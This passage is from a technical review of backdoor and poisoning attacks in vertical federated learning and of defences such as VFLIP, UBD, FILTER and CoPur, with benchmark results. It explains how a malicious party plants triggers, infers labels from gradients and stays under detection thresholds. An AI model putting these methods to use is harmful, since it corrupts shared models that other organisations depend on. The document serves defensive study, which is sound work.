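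Storage is manageable for small models. On CIFAR-10, FLForensics used 15.22 GB to store 150 checkpoints with 100 clients, or about 1 MB for each saved model or update. Fifty checkpoints gave equally good results, and ten produced a false alarm rate of 3.8%. SafeFL's server needs up to 22.40 GB of extra storage, depending on the dataset. FLForensics' storage grows in proportion to the size of the model and the number of clients, so the same 150 checkpoints would take about 6 TB with a 400 MB model. The saved updates are also sensitive, since anyone who broke into the server after training could study each client's contributions. If the server receives only the sum of the updates, it has no individual updates to save.

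## How can a malicious party be found when everyone holds different features?

In vertical systems, a passive party sends no update or complete model to examine, so defences compare its embedding of each record with the other parties' embeddings, the label or the top model's response. Some of these defences identify the party responsible, while others only flag a suspect record or repair the model.

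### Poisoning without changing labels

A wearable maker can't edit the insurer's labels, but it controls part of every training example because the insurer pairs each label with whatever embedding the wearable maker sends under that customer's identifier.

*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues) describes an attack by Zou and colleagues that exploits this. Suppose the wearable maker knows that customer A is low risk. When the insurer asks for A's embedding, the wearable maker sends the embedding of customer B, who isn't low risk, with a trigger added. The insurer then trains the top model to associate that embedding with "low risk". When the gradients come back, the wearable maker swaps those for A and B too. The effect is much the same as relabelling B as low risk, although every label is still correct.

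Other attacks add the trigger only to records that already have the target label. Cho and colleagues used two of these to test VFLIP. In BadVFL, the party replaces its own features for those records with features from other classes and then adds a fixed trigger, so the trigger is the only part of its data associated with the label. In VILLAIN, the party changes the embedding directly. It picks the numbers in the embedding that vary most between records and adds a repeating pattern to them, raising two and then lowering two. If those numbers have an average standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacker chooses a strength of 3, it adds 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and so on. Before adding the trigger, the party trains its bottom model at a higher learning rate to make the top model depend more on its embeddings.

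For either attack, if the party has one correctly labelled example, it can use the gradients to find out which records have the target label. It sends that example's embedding in place of an unlabelled record's and checks how the gradient changes. If the two records have the same label, the substitute embedding matches the record's label, so the gradient should stay small. In Cho and colleagues' tests, this method identified labels with 89% to 95% accuracy, depending on the dataset.

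The insurer needs a new embedding for every applicant, so the wearable maker can choose when to add the trigger. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a party can behave honestly throughout training and mislead only at inference, so screening during training is not enough.

### Predicting one party's embedding from another's

VFLIP relies on the trigger appearing with different embeddings in training and at inference. During training, the other parties' embeddings that accompany the trigger are typical of low-risk customers. At inference, the wearable maker uses the trigger on a high-risk applicant, so the other parties' embeddings are typical of high-risk customers. The top model still predicts "low risk", but this combination did not occur in training.

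The active party prepares for the check once the model has finished training.

1. It takes all the embeddings from the last pass through the training data, including any poisoned ones.
2. It trains a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. The training alternates between two exercises: predicting one party's embedding from all the others, and predicting it from a single other party's.
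3. It measures the prediction errors on the training data and sets a threshold for each party.

For each new record, it then checks every pair of parties. If $\hat h_{j \to i}$ is the autoencoder's prediction of party $i$'s embedding from party $j$'s alone, the score and the threshold are

$$s_{j \to i} = \lVert \hat h_{j \to i} - h_i \rVert, \qquad t_i = \mu_i + \rho\,\sigma_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of party $i$'s scores in training. Cho and colleagues set $\rho$ to 2 for four datasets and 2.5 for the fifth. Each score above the threshold counts as a vote against party $i$, and the active party flags the embedding if it gets more than $N/2$ votes, where $N$ is the number of parties.

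The active party removes any flagged embeddings and runs the rest through the autoencoder, which reconstructs every embedding, including the honest ones. The top model uses these reconstructions to make its prediction.

Suppose a pharmacy and a bank join the health centre and the wearable maker, while the insurer contributes no features. The wearable maker's scores in training had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so its threshold is 6.0. For a new applicant, the predictions from the health centre, the pharmacy and the bank miss the wearable maker's embedding by 7.1, 6.6 and 6.3. All three scores exceed the threshold, so the insurer counts three votes and flags the embedding. If the bank's score had been 5.8, the embedding would have passed, because two votes are not more than half of four.

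Because each prediction uses only one peer, a malicious peer can spoil only its own vote. The autoencoder needs to be trained on these single-peer predictions. When Cho and colleagues trained it only to predict each party from all the others, accuracy on Imagenette, a set of photographs, was between 25% and 41%. When they trained it on both tasks, accuracy was between 70% and 73%.

VFLIP can learn from poisoned data because the poisoned records still show which embeddings occur with the trigger during training. But Zhao and colleagues argue that every defence designed for vertical systems explicitly or implicitly relies on clean reference embeddings. This is probably true of VFLIP in a weak sense, since its autoencoder can recognise an unusual combination of embeddings only if it has trained on enough normal ones.

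### How many votes are enough?

A party can't vote on itself, so it has $N-1$ peers, but the rule requires more than half of $N$.

| Parties | Peers that can vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 (impossible) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 |

With two parties, VFLIP can never flag anyone. Many real vertical federations are that small, such as an insurer with its own features and one supplier, or an insurer without features and two suppliers. The embeddings would still pass through the autoencoder, which might weaken a trigger, but the insurer wouldn't learn that anything was wrong. An insurer with its own features could reasonably drop the vote and treat any large mismatch as a reason to suspect the supplier, since it knows that it isn't lying.

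With three or four parties, flagging one requires all its peers to agree, so one honest peer with barely relevant features could prevent a flag. If the bank's data has little to do with exercise, the autoencoder can predict only an average wearable embedding from it, and the bank would not vote to flag a false embedding close to that average.

Larger federations help less than the table suggests if the attackers cooperate. Cho and colleagues assume that fewer than half the parties are malicious, so eight parties may include three attackers. If the three add their triggers to the same training records, the autoencoder may learn that these triggers occur together. Then the attackers wouldn't vote against each other, and all five honest parties would have to vote against an attacker to flag it. The same is true for any number of parties when there are as many attackers as the assumption allows.

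An attacker also votes against honest parties. Given a trigger that means "low risk", the autoencoder predicts the health records of a low-risk customer, so the health centre's honest embedding looks wrong. With three parties, the attacker needs only one mistaken vote from an honest peer to get the health centre flagged. Attackers need two mistaken votes when there are four parties and one attacker, or eight parties and three attackers.

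### How well did VFLIP work?

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP on three photo datasets, on NUS-WIDE, which combines image and text features, and on customer records from a bank's marketing campaign. They divided the features among four parties, one of them an attacker, or among eight parties, three of them attackers who shared information and acted together. They report that VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. The table gives averages over their attacks, without a defence and then with VFLIP.

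| Dataset | Attack success, 1 attacker in 4 | Accuracy, 1 attacker in 4 | Attack success, 3 attackers in 8 | Accuracy, 3 attackers in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% → 6.4% | 76.6% → 74.9% | 99.7% → 6.9% | 73.1% → 69.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 74.1% → 6.2% | 63.8% → 62.2% | 99.9% → 3.8% | 60.2% → 57.3% |
| Imagenette | 86.8% → 5.7% | 74.0% → 71.5% | 99.2% → 3.0% | 70.7% → 66.8% |
| NUS-WIDE | 90.5% → 8.9% | 83.1% → 80.8% | 99.9% → 11.0% | 82.3% → 79.6% |
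| Bank Marketing | 66.3% → 9.5% | 93.8% → 91.0% | 100.0% → 17.4% | 93.6% → 90.6% |

The defence lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points with one attacker and by 2.6 to 3.9 points with three. Some loss is unavoidable because the top model receives reconstructed embeddings even when nobody has attacked. Cho and colleagues also tried four general-purpose defences, such as pruning the model and adding noise to the gradients. With three attackers, none brought the attack success rate below 80% in any test.

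VFLIP helped least where the attack was already weak. When the BadVFL attacker had to infer the labels on CINIC-10, VFLIP lowered its success rate from 21.1% to 13.9%. Triggers too faint for the vote to flag were still mostly ineffective. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction, which removes much of a faint trigger anyway.

They also tested attackers who know how VFLIP works. VFLIP's autoencoder learns from the last pass through the training data, so during that pass these attackers add the trigger to some records without the target label. The autoencoder then learns to accept the trigger alongside other kinds of embeddings. But the top model also trains on these records, which weakens its association between the trigger and the target label. As the attackers did this more often, their success against VFLIP rose slightly, while their success against an undefended model fell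 sharply.

This is good evidence against one obvious way of evading VFLIP. It doesn't cover an attacker that keeps its changes small enough to stay below the threshold, much as horizontal attackers can stay within the honest spread. Such an attacker has more room when the parties' features have little in common. The tests probably understate this problem because most of them split single photographs between parties, and neighbouring parts of a photograph are closely related. (Zhao and colleagues later retested VFLIP on less artificial data, with much worse results.)

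Cho and colleagues plot the scores of clean and triggered embeddings, which overlap only slightly. However, they don't report how often the vote flagged the malicious party or an honest one. The low attack success rates show that the whole procedure works on these datasets, but they don't measure detection alone, because the reconstruction also lowers them.

### Comparing predictions

VFLMonitor, another defence used at inference, compares the parties' predictions rather than their embeddings. It targets the kind of attack Qiu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022), in which a single malicious party forces the model to give the answer that party wants. The countermeasures they tried had limited effect and usually made the model less accurate.

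According to Zhao and colleagues, VFLMonitor uses the $k$ highest-ranked classes in each party's predictions. If the health centre's embedding suggests "high risk" or "medium risk" and the wearable maker's suggests only "low risk", the disagreement is a warning. With several parties, the active party could in principle suspect whichever one disagrees with the rest.

Choosing $k$, the number of classes in each party's list, is difficult. If the method checks whether the parties' lists overlap, then $k=1$ would flag many honest records, because honest parties with different features often favour different classes. With four classes and $k=3$, any two lists must share at least two classes, so the method could never flag an attack. Zhao and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on $k$, and a real active party would have no labelled attacks to tune it on.

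GBD instead checks for the backdoor's effect on the top model. In *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate two measures for each record at inference, Class Activation Probability and Class Activation Contribution. These use the link between triggered records and the target label, and differences in how the top model responds to clean and triggered records. Together they estimate how likely a record is to contain a trigger. Yuan and colleagues report high accuracy on both tabular data and images.

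GBD flags the record but does not identify the malicious party. If the insurer has five suppliers, a flag means it should not trust the prediction for this applicant, but any of the five could have sent the trigger. The insurer could still send the application to a human underwriter instead of relying on the model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Chen and colleagues propose UBD, a defence for an active party that has finished training and suspects a backdoor. It needs the embeddings and labels from training and a small set of records known to be clean, for which they set aside 5% of the training data. The active party repeats UBD's first four steps for every class.

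1. It selects the training records that have this label and that the model also assigns to this class.
2. It sorts their embeddings into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect, on the assumption that an attacker poisons only a minority of records.
3. It subtracts the average embedding of the clean records in the class from the average of the suspect cluster. The difference is a candidate trigger.
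4. It adds this candidate to clean records from the other classes and measures how many the model now assigns to this class.
5. It takes the class with the highest share as the attacker's target. It then retrains the top model to give the correct label even when the trigger is present, while keeping its behaviour on clean records stable.

Suppose two parties each send two numbers per record. In the low-risk class, the suspect cluster averages (1.0, 0.5) for the first party and (3.2, −2.1) for the second, while the clean records average (1.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9). The candidate trigger is the difference between these averages, (−0.1, 0.1) and (3.0, −3.0). If adding it to other customers' numbers makes the model classify 95% of them as low-risk, the insurer has very likely found the backdoor.

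UBD uses this result only to repair the top model. But almost all of the candidate trigger lies in the second party's numbers, so the insurer could also use the trigger to identify the malicious party. Chen and colleagues don't do this, and their experiments involved only two participants. The idea seems worth testing, because the trigger is an average over many records and may be stronger evidence than a single odd embedding.

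UBD was very effective at repair. Against VILLAIN and the swapping attack, it brought the attack success rate from between 88% and 100% down to between 0% and 11% on four datasets. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points and sometimes rose. Its success at identifying the poisoned records was much less even:

| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned records caught | Clean records flagged | Attack success after repair |
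|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Swapping | 89.3% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 100% | 0% | 1.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | Swapping | 69.6% | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| NUS-WIDE | VILLAIN | 100% | 0% | 2.2% |
| CINIC-10 | Swapping | 60.3% | 39.8% | 10.8% |
| CINIC-10 | VILLAIN | 53.1% | 44.5% | 5.7% |
| Imagenette | Swapping | 91.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Imagenette | VILLAIN | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On CINIC-10, the clustering found VILLAIN's poisoned records little better than random selection would, yet the repair still removed most of the backdoor. Either a rough guess at the trigger is enough for the repair to work, or retraining on clean records removed much of the backdoor. In both cases, a successful repair is not evidence that the defence has found the poisoned records, let alone the party that sent them.

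The second step fails if the attacker poisons most of the target class, because the smaller cluster would then be the clean one. Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of records for the swapping attack and 5% for VILLAIN, while Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP with poisoning budgets of up to 90%. The fifth step returns a target class even when there is no backdoor, because some class always has the highest share. The insurer should check whether that share is high enough to be suspicious.

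### Filtering records during training

Hu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *FILTER*, try to stop the top model from learning the backdoor. They assume that the attacker already knows some labels and can start poisoning at any time, so the active party can't trust a record just because it looked clean earlier. *FILTER* applies two filters to each batch late in training.

The first filter detects embeddings that are too similar. An attacker that replaces its embeddings with a trigger, even with some noise added, will send many that are almost identical. For each party and each label, the active party groups embeddings that lie within a set distance of one another. It then gives random labels to the records in the party's largest group so the top model can't learn to associate the trigger with the target.

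This filter examines one party at a time, so it also shows whose embeddings are suspicious. But an honest party may send duplicates too. If a supplier knows only each customer's age band and region, customers who match on both will get identical embeddings.

The second filter catches triggers that the attacker adds to otherwise normal embeddings. It works because a backdoored model predicts triggered records with unusual confidence.

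1. After a set number of passes through the data, the active party creates a second top model with new random weights. It trains this model only on the records that the original top model predicts worst, since these are unlikely to contain the trigger.
2. It compares the two models' losses on each record. If $\ell_s$ is the loss of the original model and $\ell_c$ that of the new one, the score is

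$$\frac{\ell_s}{\lvert \ell_s - \ell_c \rvert}$$

3. It trains the new model on the records with the highest scores and gradually includes more of them.
4. At the end, it takes the records with the lowest scores, shuffles their labels and trains the new model on them, to remove whatever part of the backdoor got through.

A triggered record might have a loss of 0.02 in the original model and 2.02 in the new one, for a score of 0.01. An ordinary record with losses of 0.10 and 0.15 would score 2. The low score means that the original model has learned something about the record that the new model hasn't. This could be a trigger or a rare but legitimate pattern that the new model hasn't been trained on enough.

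Hu and colleagues report that, across five datasets, FILTER lowered the success rates of four attacks to about the level of random guessing and kept accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data. The second filter combines all the parties' embeddings, so it flags records without showing who altered them. Because both filters work during training, neither checks what a party sends afterwards.

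### Finding the nearest plausible record

*CoPur*, like VFLIP, corrects the embeddings at inference, but it has a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Xie and colleagues designed it for sensors that belong to one operator, such as those in a phone and a smartwatch. They assume that nobody attacks during training, so an autoencoder can learn which combinations of embeddings occur in honest data. At inference, some sensors may send false embeddings or none at all.

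CoPur looks for the plausible combination that requires changing the fewest parties' embeddings. Solving this exactly is impractical, so it minimises the total distance instead:

$$\min_{l} \sum_i \lVert h_i - l_i \rVert \quad \text{such that } l \text{ is a plausible combination}$$

Here $h_i$ is what party $i$ sent and $l_i$ is the corrected version. The sum covers only the parties that sent something. In practice, the autoencoder is imperfect, so CoPur accepts combinations that the autoencoder can reconstruct with a small error.

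Suppose three parties each send one number, and in honest data the three numbers are always equal. The active party receives 2, 2 and 9. CoPur recovers the right answer by changing them all to 2, which gives the smallest possible total distance, 7. Minimising the squared distances would give the average, 4.33, and spread the error over all three parties. CoPur's correction also shows who is responsible, since only the third party's number changes.

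The guarantee depends on how much the parties' data overlaps. Let $e_i$ be the false part of a malicious party's embedding, and let $v$ be the difference between the true combination and some other plausible one. If $S$ contains the honest parties and $C$ the malicious ones, the true combination has a total distance of $\sum_{C}\lVert e_i\rVert$, and the alternative has

$$\sum_{i \in S}\lVert v_i\rVert + \sum_{i \in C}\lVert e_i - v_i\rVert \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in C}\lVert e_i\rVert + \Big(\sum_{i \in S}\lVert v_i\rVert - \sum_{i \in C}\lVert v_i\rVert\Big)$$

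CoPur therefore selects the true combination whenever the bracket is positive, however large the false part is. This requires any two plausible records to differ more in the honest parties' embeddings than in the malicious parties'. If every party holds the same information, CoPur can tolerate almost half of them being malicious.

Suppose two applicants are alike except that the first exercises and the second doesn't. The honest parties' embeddings are the same for both, so the condition fails. The wearable maker can make the second applicant look like the first, and the result is a plausible customer. No comparison between parties, including VFLIP's, can expose this.

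*RIP*, a later paper on checking each participant separately, makes the related criticism that a false embedding close to the plausible combinations may keep some of its influence after the correction.

Liu, Xie and colleagues tested CoPur on readings from phones and watches and on NUS-WIDE, and report that it was much more robust than earlier defences. They acknowledge that a malicious party in a vertical federation would probably also attack during training. The autoencoder might then learn to treat the trigger as normal data. An insurer that doesn't trust its suppliers would need another way to obtain clean embeddings before using CoPur.

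### Untargeted poisoning

Most of these defences look for a link to one target class, so they are poorly suited to detecting a party that only wants to make the model worse. UBD searches for a trigger that makes the model assign other records to one class, and GBD measures a record's connection to a target label. A party that sends random numbers creates no such trigger or connection for them to detect.

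CoPur explicitly covers untargeted attacks at inference. Liu, Xie and colleagues designed one for their tests, called feature-flipping, which requires no knowledge of the model, the labels or the other parties' features. CoPur's correction works the same way whatever the attacker's goal. VFLIP was built for backdoors, but its vote should also flag a party that trained honestly and then starts sending noise, since the noise wouldn't match any peer's prediction.

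Noise during training is harder to catch. VFLIP sets each party's threshold from that party's own prediction errors. If the wearable maker has sent noise from the beginning, its errors were always large, so its threshold is high and later noise looks normal. The top model would probably learn to ignore those embeddings, which would limit the damage, but the insurer would still be paying for useless data. The VertiComb experiment showed that a party that reverses its training steps can do far more harm, and none of these methods tests for that directly.

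### From a suspect record to a named party

| Method | When it acts | What it identifies | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFLIP | Inference | One party's embedding of one record | Removes it and reconstructs all embeddings |
| VFLMonitor | Inference | A suspect record, and possibly the party that disagrees | Tries to recover the prediction |
| GBD | Inference | A suspect record | Leaves the response to the active party |
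| UBD | After training | The target class and suspect training records | Retrains the top model |
| FILTER | Late in training | Suspect records, and in one filter the party that sent near-duplicates | Gives them random labels and trains a new top model |
| CoPur | Inference | Nobody explicitly, but the correction shows whose embeddings changed | Predicts from the corrected embeddings |

Even VFLIP checks one embedding at a time, and a single flag is weak evidence against a company. An insurer deciding whether to drop a supplier would have to add up the flags over many applicants. Suppose VFLIP wrongly flags 1% of each honest party's embeddings. Over 10,000 applicants, an honest supplier would collect about 100 flags, and if the mistakes were independent, the count would usually be between 80 and 120. A supplier that tampered with 500 applications would stand out even if VFLIP caught only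 half of them. If a supplier took bribes from just ten applicants, the extra flags would be too few to distinguish from this normal variation, although VFLIP might still protect the insurer from most of the ten.

A high count can also have an innocent cause. If the wearable maker launches a new device that records steps differently, its embeddings may stop matching the other parties' for every customer who buys one. VFLIP would correctly detect the mismatch, but the insurer would be wrong to conclude that the wearable maker was cheating. Before acting on the count, the insurer would need to ask the wearable maker what had changed. It might also audit the wearable maker's computations with a system such as Huang's.

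## Do detectors for vertical federated learning work on realistic data?

Most of the tests described so far split each photograph into pieces and gave each party one piece. *VertiBench* (2023), a benchmark for vertical learning, argues that dividing features evenly makes the parties' data balanced and strongly correlated, which is often not true of real parties. This matters for any method that predicts one party's embedding from another's. Wu and colleagues also found a large gap between the data that vertical algorithms assume and the data in real databases.

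BVBench (Zhao et al., August 2026) tests nine backdoor attacks and eight defences, mostly on data with natural divisions between the parties. Both the attacks and the defences did much worse than in the papers that introduced them. However, some of the defences' worst results are hard to interpret as evidence about detection.

### The design of BVBench

Earlier studies used different networks, optimisers and learning rates. Zhao and colleagues found that small changes in these choices could favour one method over another, so they trained every model with the same optimiser and learning rate for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The attacks and defences mostly kept the settings their inventors had used for CIFAR-10, which BVBench includes only as a reference.

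| Dataset | Type of data | Parties | Classes | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Movement readings from phones | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and patient details | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings of vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUSWIDE | Features of online photographs | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |
| CIFAR-10 (reference) | Photographs cut in two | 2 | 10 | 60,000 |

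Four of the defences are VFLIP, VFLMonitor, UBD and GBD. The other four are general-purpose: pruning the gradients the active party returns, adding noise to them, normalising the embeddings, and randomly dropping parts of them.

BVBench's "accuracy" is the average of the classes' F1 scores, not the share of correct predictions. A class's F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of records assigned to the class that belong there, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's records that the model finds. Because every class has equal weight, a model that fails on small classes scores poorly even if most of its predictions are right. The benchmark also measures recovery, which is the same score calculated on attacked records.

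### What can the attacker and the defender know?

Zhao and colleagues object to the assumptions behind all nine attacks. An insurer has no duty to tell its suppliers what its model predicts, so in the paper's threat model the attacker doesn't know what the classes mean, how many there are, or any record's label. None of the nine attacks would be feasible under these conditions. The attacker would instead have to sort customers into groups without labels, plant a different trigger for each group, and then, once the model is in use, find out what each trigger does.

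Liu and colleagues, who studied parties that cheat only at inference, disagree. They argue that participants have a common goal and typically share a few training examples beforehand, and that an attacker could also buy labelled data or find it in public sources.

How much an attacker knows about the task and its labels probably depends on the federation. A wearable maker that supplies data to an insurer can guess what the insurer wants to predict, and one of its employees may know a label because she knows the outcome of her own insurance application. A company that supplies data for an unnamed task knows much less. It seems safer to test detectors against attackers that have some labels. BVBench in effect does this by giving each attack the knowledge it was designed to use.

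Under the threat model, the defender also cannot have clean reference embeddings or know how many parties are malicious. Zhao and colleagues say that all four vertical defences break this rule, at least implicitly.

This criticism clearly applies to UBD, which needs clean records equal to 5% of the training data. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because an active party needs validation data anyway. But even if an insurer has checked the labels of its validation records, it still has to get the embeddings for those records from the wearable maker, which can tamper with them too.

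It is less convincing for VFLIP, which learns from embeddings that may already be poisoned. Cho and colleagues report stable results even with a poisoning budget of 90%. But their attackers normally add triggers only to records with the target label, which make up about a tenth of CIFAR-10, so about nine in ten of all embeddings would still be clean. VFLIP therefore needs most embeddings to be clean, but this is a much weaker requirement than a clean reference set because the active party doesn't have to know which ones are clean.

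### How well did the attacks work?

BVBench averages attack success over all true classes and all target classes. This makes it possible to calculate the score of a trigger that does nothing. Let $C$ be the number of classes and $P(t \mid c)$ the share of records from class $c$ that the model assigns to class $t$. Because every record gets exactly one answer, the average is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_t \frac{1}{C}\sum_c P(t \mid c) = \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_c 1 = \frac{1}{C}$$

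This holds for both good and bad models. The table compares the nine attacks with this baseline. Two of the attacks are called BadVFL. The asterisk marks the one that Cho and colleagues used against VFLIP, and the other comes from *BadVFL* (2023).

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with no effect | 10.0% | 25.0% | 5.6% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
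| BackSplitVFL | 88.0% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 98.8% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| LMP | 92.0% | 69.4% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| PMP | 49.6% | 29.8% | 42.5% | 32.9% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| LFBA | 26.3% | 21.1% | 7.9% | 78.4% | 95.1% | 98.4% |
| BadVFL* | 57.2% | 26.2% | 6.8% | 73.6% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| HijackVFL | 64.1% | 38.9% | 7.8% | 28.8% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| BAEVFL | 68.1% | 27.5% | 5.6% | 27.9% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
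| BadVFL | 15.5% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 49.9% |
| VILLAIN | 10.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 40.9% | 55.3% |

The success rates of most attacks depended heavily on the dataset. BadVFL* ranged from 6.8% on KUHAR, barely above the baseline, to 99.2% on NUSWIDE. Some attacks also damaged the model enough for the active party to notice. For example, VILLAIN reduced accuracy on KUHAR from 62.9% to 12.4%.

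Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong, but BackSplitVFL succeeded at least 72% of the time on every dataset. It did worse when it had to plant triggers for several classes at once. On Satellite, it then worked perfectly for the largest class and failed completely for the others. This limitation would matter little to an attacker who wants only one outcome, such as "low risk".

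VILLAIN's result on CIFAR-10 is exactly what a useless trigger would achieve, but Cho and colleagues measured its success at 87% to nearly 100% on the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues attribute such differences to their common training setup. This is a good reason to distrust success rates from any single setup, including BVBench's, because a real attacker can adjust its bottom model and learning rate to suit the federation it joins.

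The results could also change from one epoch to the next. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. A different random seed produced a different pattern. The 33.3% in the table may therefore depend partly on when training stopped. It could mean that the trigger had no effect, or it could be the average for an attack that always worked for one target class and never for the other two.

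LFBA's success also depended partly on how accurate the attacker's labels were. On the Vehicle dataset, making them 20% less accurate reduced the success rate by more than 25%, but on the Satellite dataset LFBA failed even with perfect labels.

### How well did the defences work?

The next table gives accuracy on trigger-free records, attack success, and recovery, in that order. Each is averaged over all attacks and target classes.

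| Dataset | No defence | VFLIP | VFLMonitor | UBD | GBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 63.7 / 37.3 / 48.2 | 18.7 / 30.6 / 17.6 | 56.2 / 30.7 / 49.8 | 66.1 / 36.3 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 21.2 / 43.2 |
| KUHAR | 62.8 / 20.5 / 27.2 | 0.3 / 6.2 / 0.3 | 26.2 / 7.1 / 16.2 | 50.6 / 21.5 / 28.5 | 60.0 / 15.2 / 26.0 |
| PTB-XL | 41.9 / 49.5 / 27.8 | 5.1 / 24.4 / 6.8 | 25.4 / 25.5 / 18.6 | 39.5 / 50.0 / 23.6 | 40.5 / 30.1 / 26.3 |
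| Vehicle | 83.7 / 73.7 / 35.7 | 22.4 / 33.6 / 21.3 | 62.5 / 29.0 / 31.8 | 83.1 / 72.1 / 31.6 | 81.1 / 37.6 / 32.1 |
| NUSWIDE | 78.1 / 82.8 / 49.4 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 41.9 | 76.7 / 60.1 / 73.2 | 76.9 / 72.5 / 59.0 | 74.0 / 71.8 / 47.9 |

UBD hardly reduced attack success except on NUSWIDE, although Chen and colleagues report that it gives state-of-the-art protection against several types of backdoor. VFLMonitor raised recovery on NUSWIDE from 49.4% to 73.2% with little loss of accuracy, but on KUHAR it reduced the model's accuracy by more than half. VFLIP, VFLMonitor and UBD are all designed to correct the prediction, but in 11 of their 15 results, recovery was lower than with no defence.

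GBD looks better if the aim is only to detect suspect records. Its poor recovery matters less then, because Yuan and colleagues designed it to flag records, not to correct predictions. On Vehicle, it cut attack success from 73.7% to 37.6% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. On KUHAR and NUSWIDE, however, most of the attacks' success remained.

Two of the general-purpose defences did surprisingly well on NUSWIDE. Normalising the embeddings reduced attack success to 54.0%, close to the 50% baseline, with 76.7% accuracy and 68.3% recovery. Adding noise to the gradients gave 54.4% attack success, 75.9% accuracy and 71.6% recovery. But normalisation made no difference on Vehicle, and noise reduced accuracy on PTB-XL from 41.9% to 14.2%.

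### What happened to VFLIP?

On KUHAR, VFLIP cut attack success from 20.48% to 6.18%, but accuracy fell from 62.81% to 0.31%. With accuracy that low, the drop in attack success isn't useful. The results look like those of a model that gives the same answer for every record, which would be immune to backdoors.

If a model always predicts a class that contains a share $p$ of the records, that class has an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$ and every other class scores 0. With 18 classes and $p = 3\%$, the average F1 score is 0.32% and attack success is at the baseline of 5.56%. The match is even closer on NUSWIDE, where attack success was exactly 50.00% and accuracy and recovery were both 41.94%. A model that always predicted a class with about 72% of the records would also score 41.94%.

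On Satellite, VFLIP brought attack success below 10% for three target classes but raised it for the largest one. A model that assigns nearly every input to the largest class would produce the same pattern, even if triggers had no effect on its predictions.

VFLIP's published voting rule can't flag anyone when there are only two parties, as in BVBench's experiments on KUHAR and Vehicle. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that VFLIP detected attacks well on Vehicle, and they don't explain how they applied the vote.

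They may have accepted a single vote. In that case, VFLIP could easily flag both parties when there is a mismatch between them, since each one's embedding would predict the other's poorly. BVBench would still count this as a success because it measures whether a defence detects the attacked record. But the active party wouldn't know which supplier was to blame, and VFLIP would have no unflagged embeddings from which to reconstruct the flagged ones.

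The vote can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also collapsed with five parties. Perhaps the autoencoder learned little more than each party's average embedding, so the top model received almost the same input for every record. VFLIP could still detect large triggers, because they lie far from the average. This would explain how it detected attacks on Vehicle while making the model useless.

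It isn't clear whether VFLIP or BVBench's version of it is at fault. Cho and colleagues used nearly the same VFLIP settings for photographs, mixed image and text features, and bank records, and lost only a few points of accuracy on each. Zhao and colleagues say they use CIFAR-10 to validate their versions of published methods, but there are no CIFAR-10 results in their table of defence results.

In *ProtoGuard-SL*, a third group (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026) obtained results in between. They ran VFLIP with four parties, one of them malicious, on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and bank marketing records. With VFLIP, attacks still succeeded 27% to 39% of the time, and accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points. Shui and Jin's group used different networks from Cho's group and were comparing VFLIP with their own method. Even so, two independent groups have now found VFLIP much less effective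 than its inventors did.

### Are effective attacks easy to see?

The most encouraging finding for defenders comes from a much simpler test. Zhao and colleagues take the largest number in an embedding, ignoring its sign, and compare it with the largest numbers in the same party's training embeddings. If $r$ is this number and $F(r)$ is the share of training embeddings with a value no higher than $r$, the stealthiness score is

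$$S = \min\big(1,\; 2\,(1 - F(r))\big)$$

Suppose the wearable maker sends (0.4, −3.0, 1.2), so $r$ is 3.0. If 60% of its training embeddings have an $r$ no higher than 3.0, the score is 0.8. If 99.5% do, the score is 0.01. An embedding whose $r$ is at or below the median scores 1, so only unusually large values look suspicious.

They measure how well the score separates attacked embeddings from clean ones with the ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked embedding gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. For example, if three clean embeddings score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and two attacked ones score 0.3 and 0.01, the attacked embedding has the lower, more suspicious score in five of the six pairs,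 so the ROC-AUC is 0.83.

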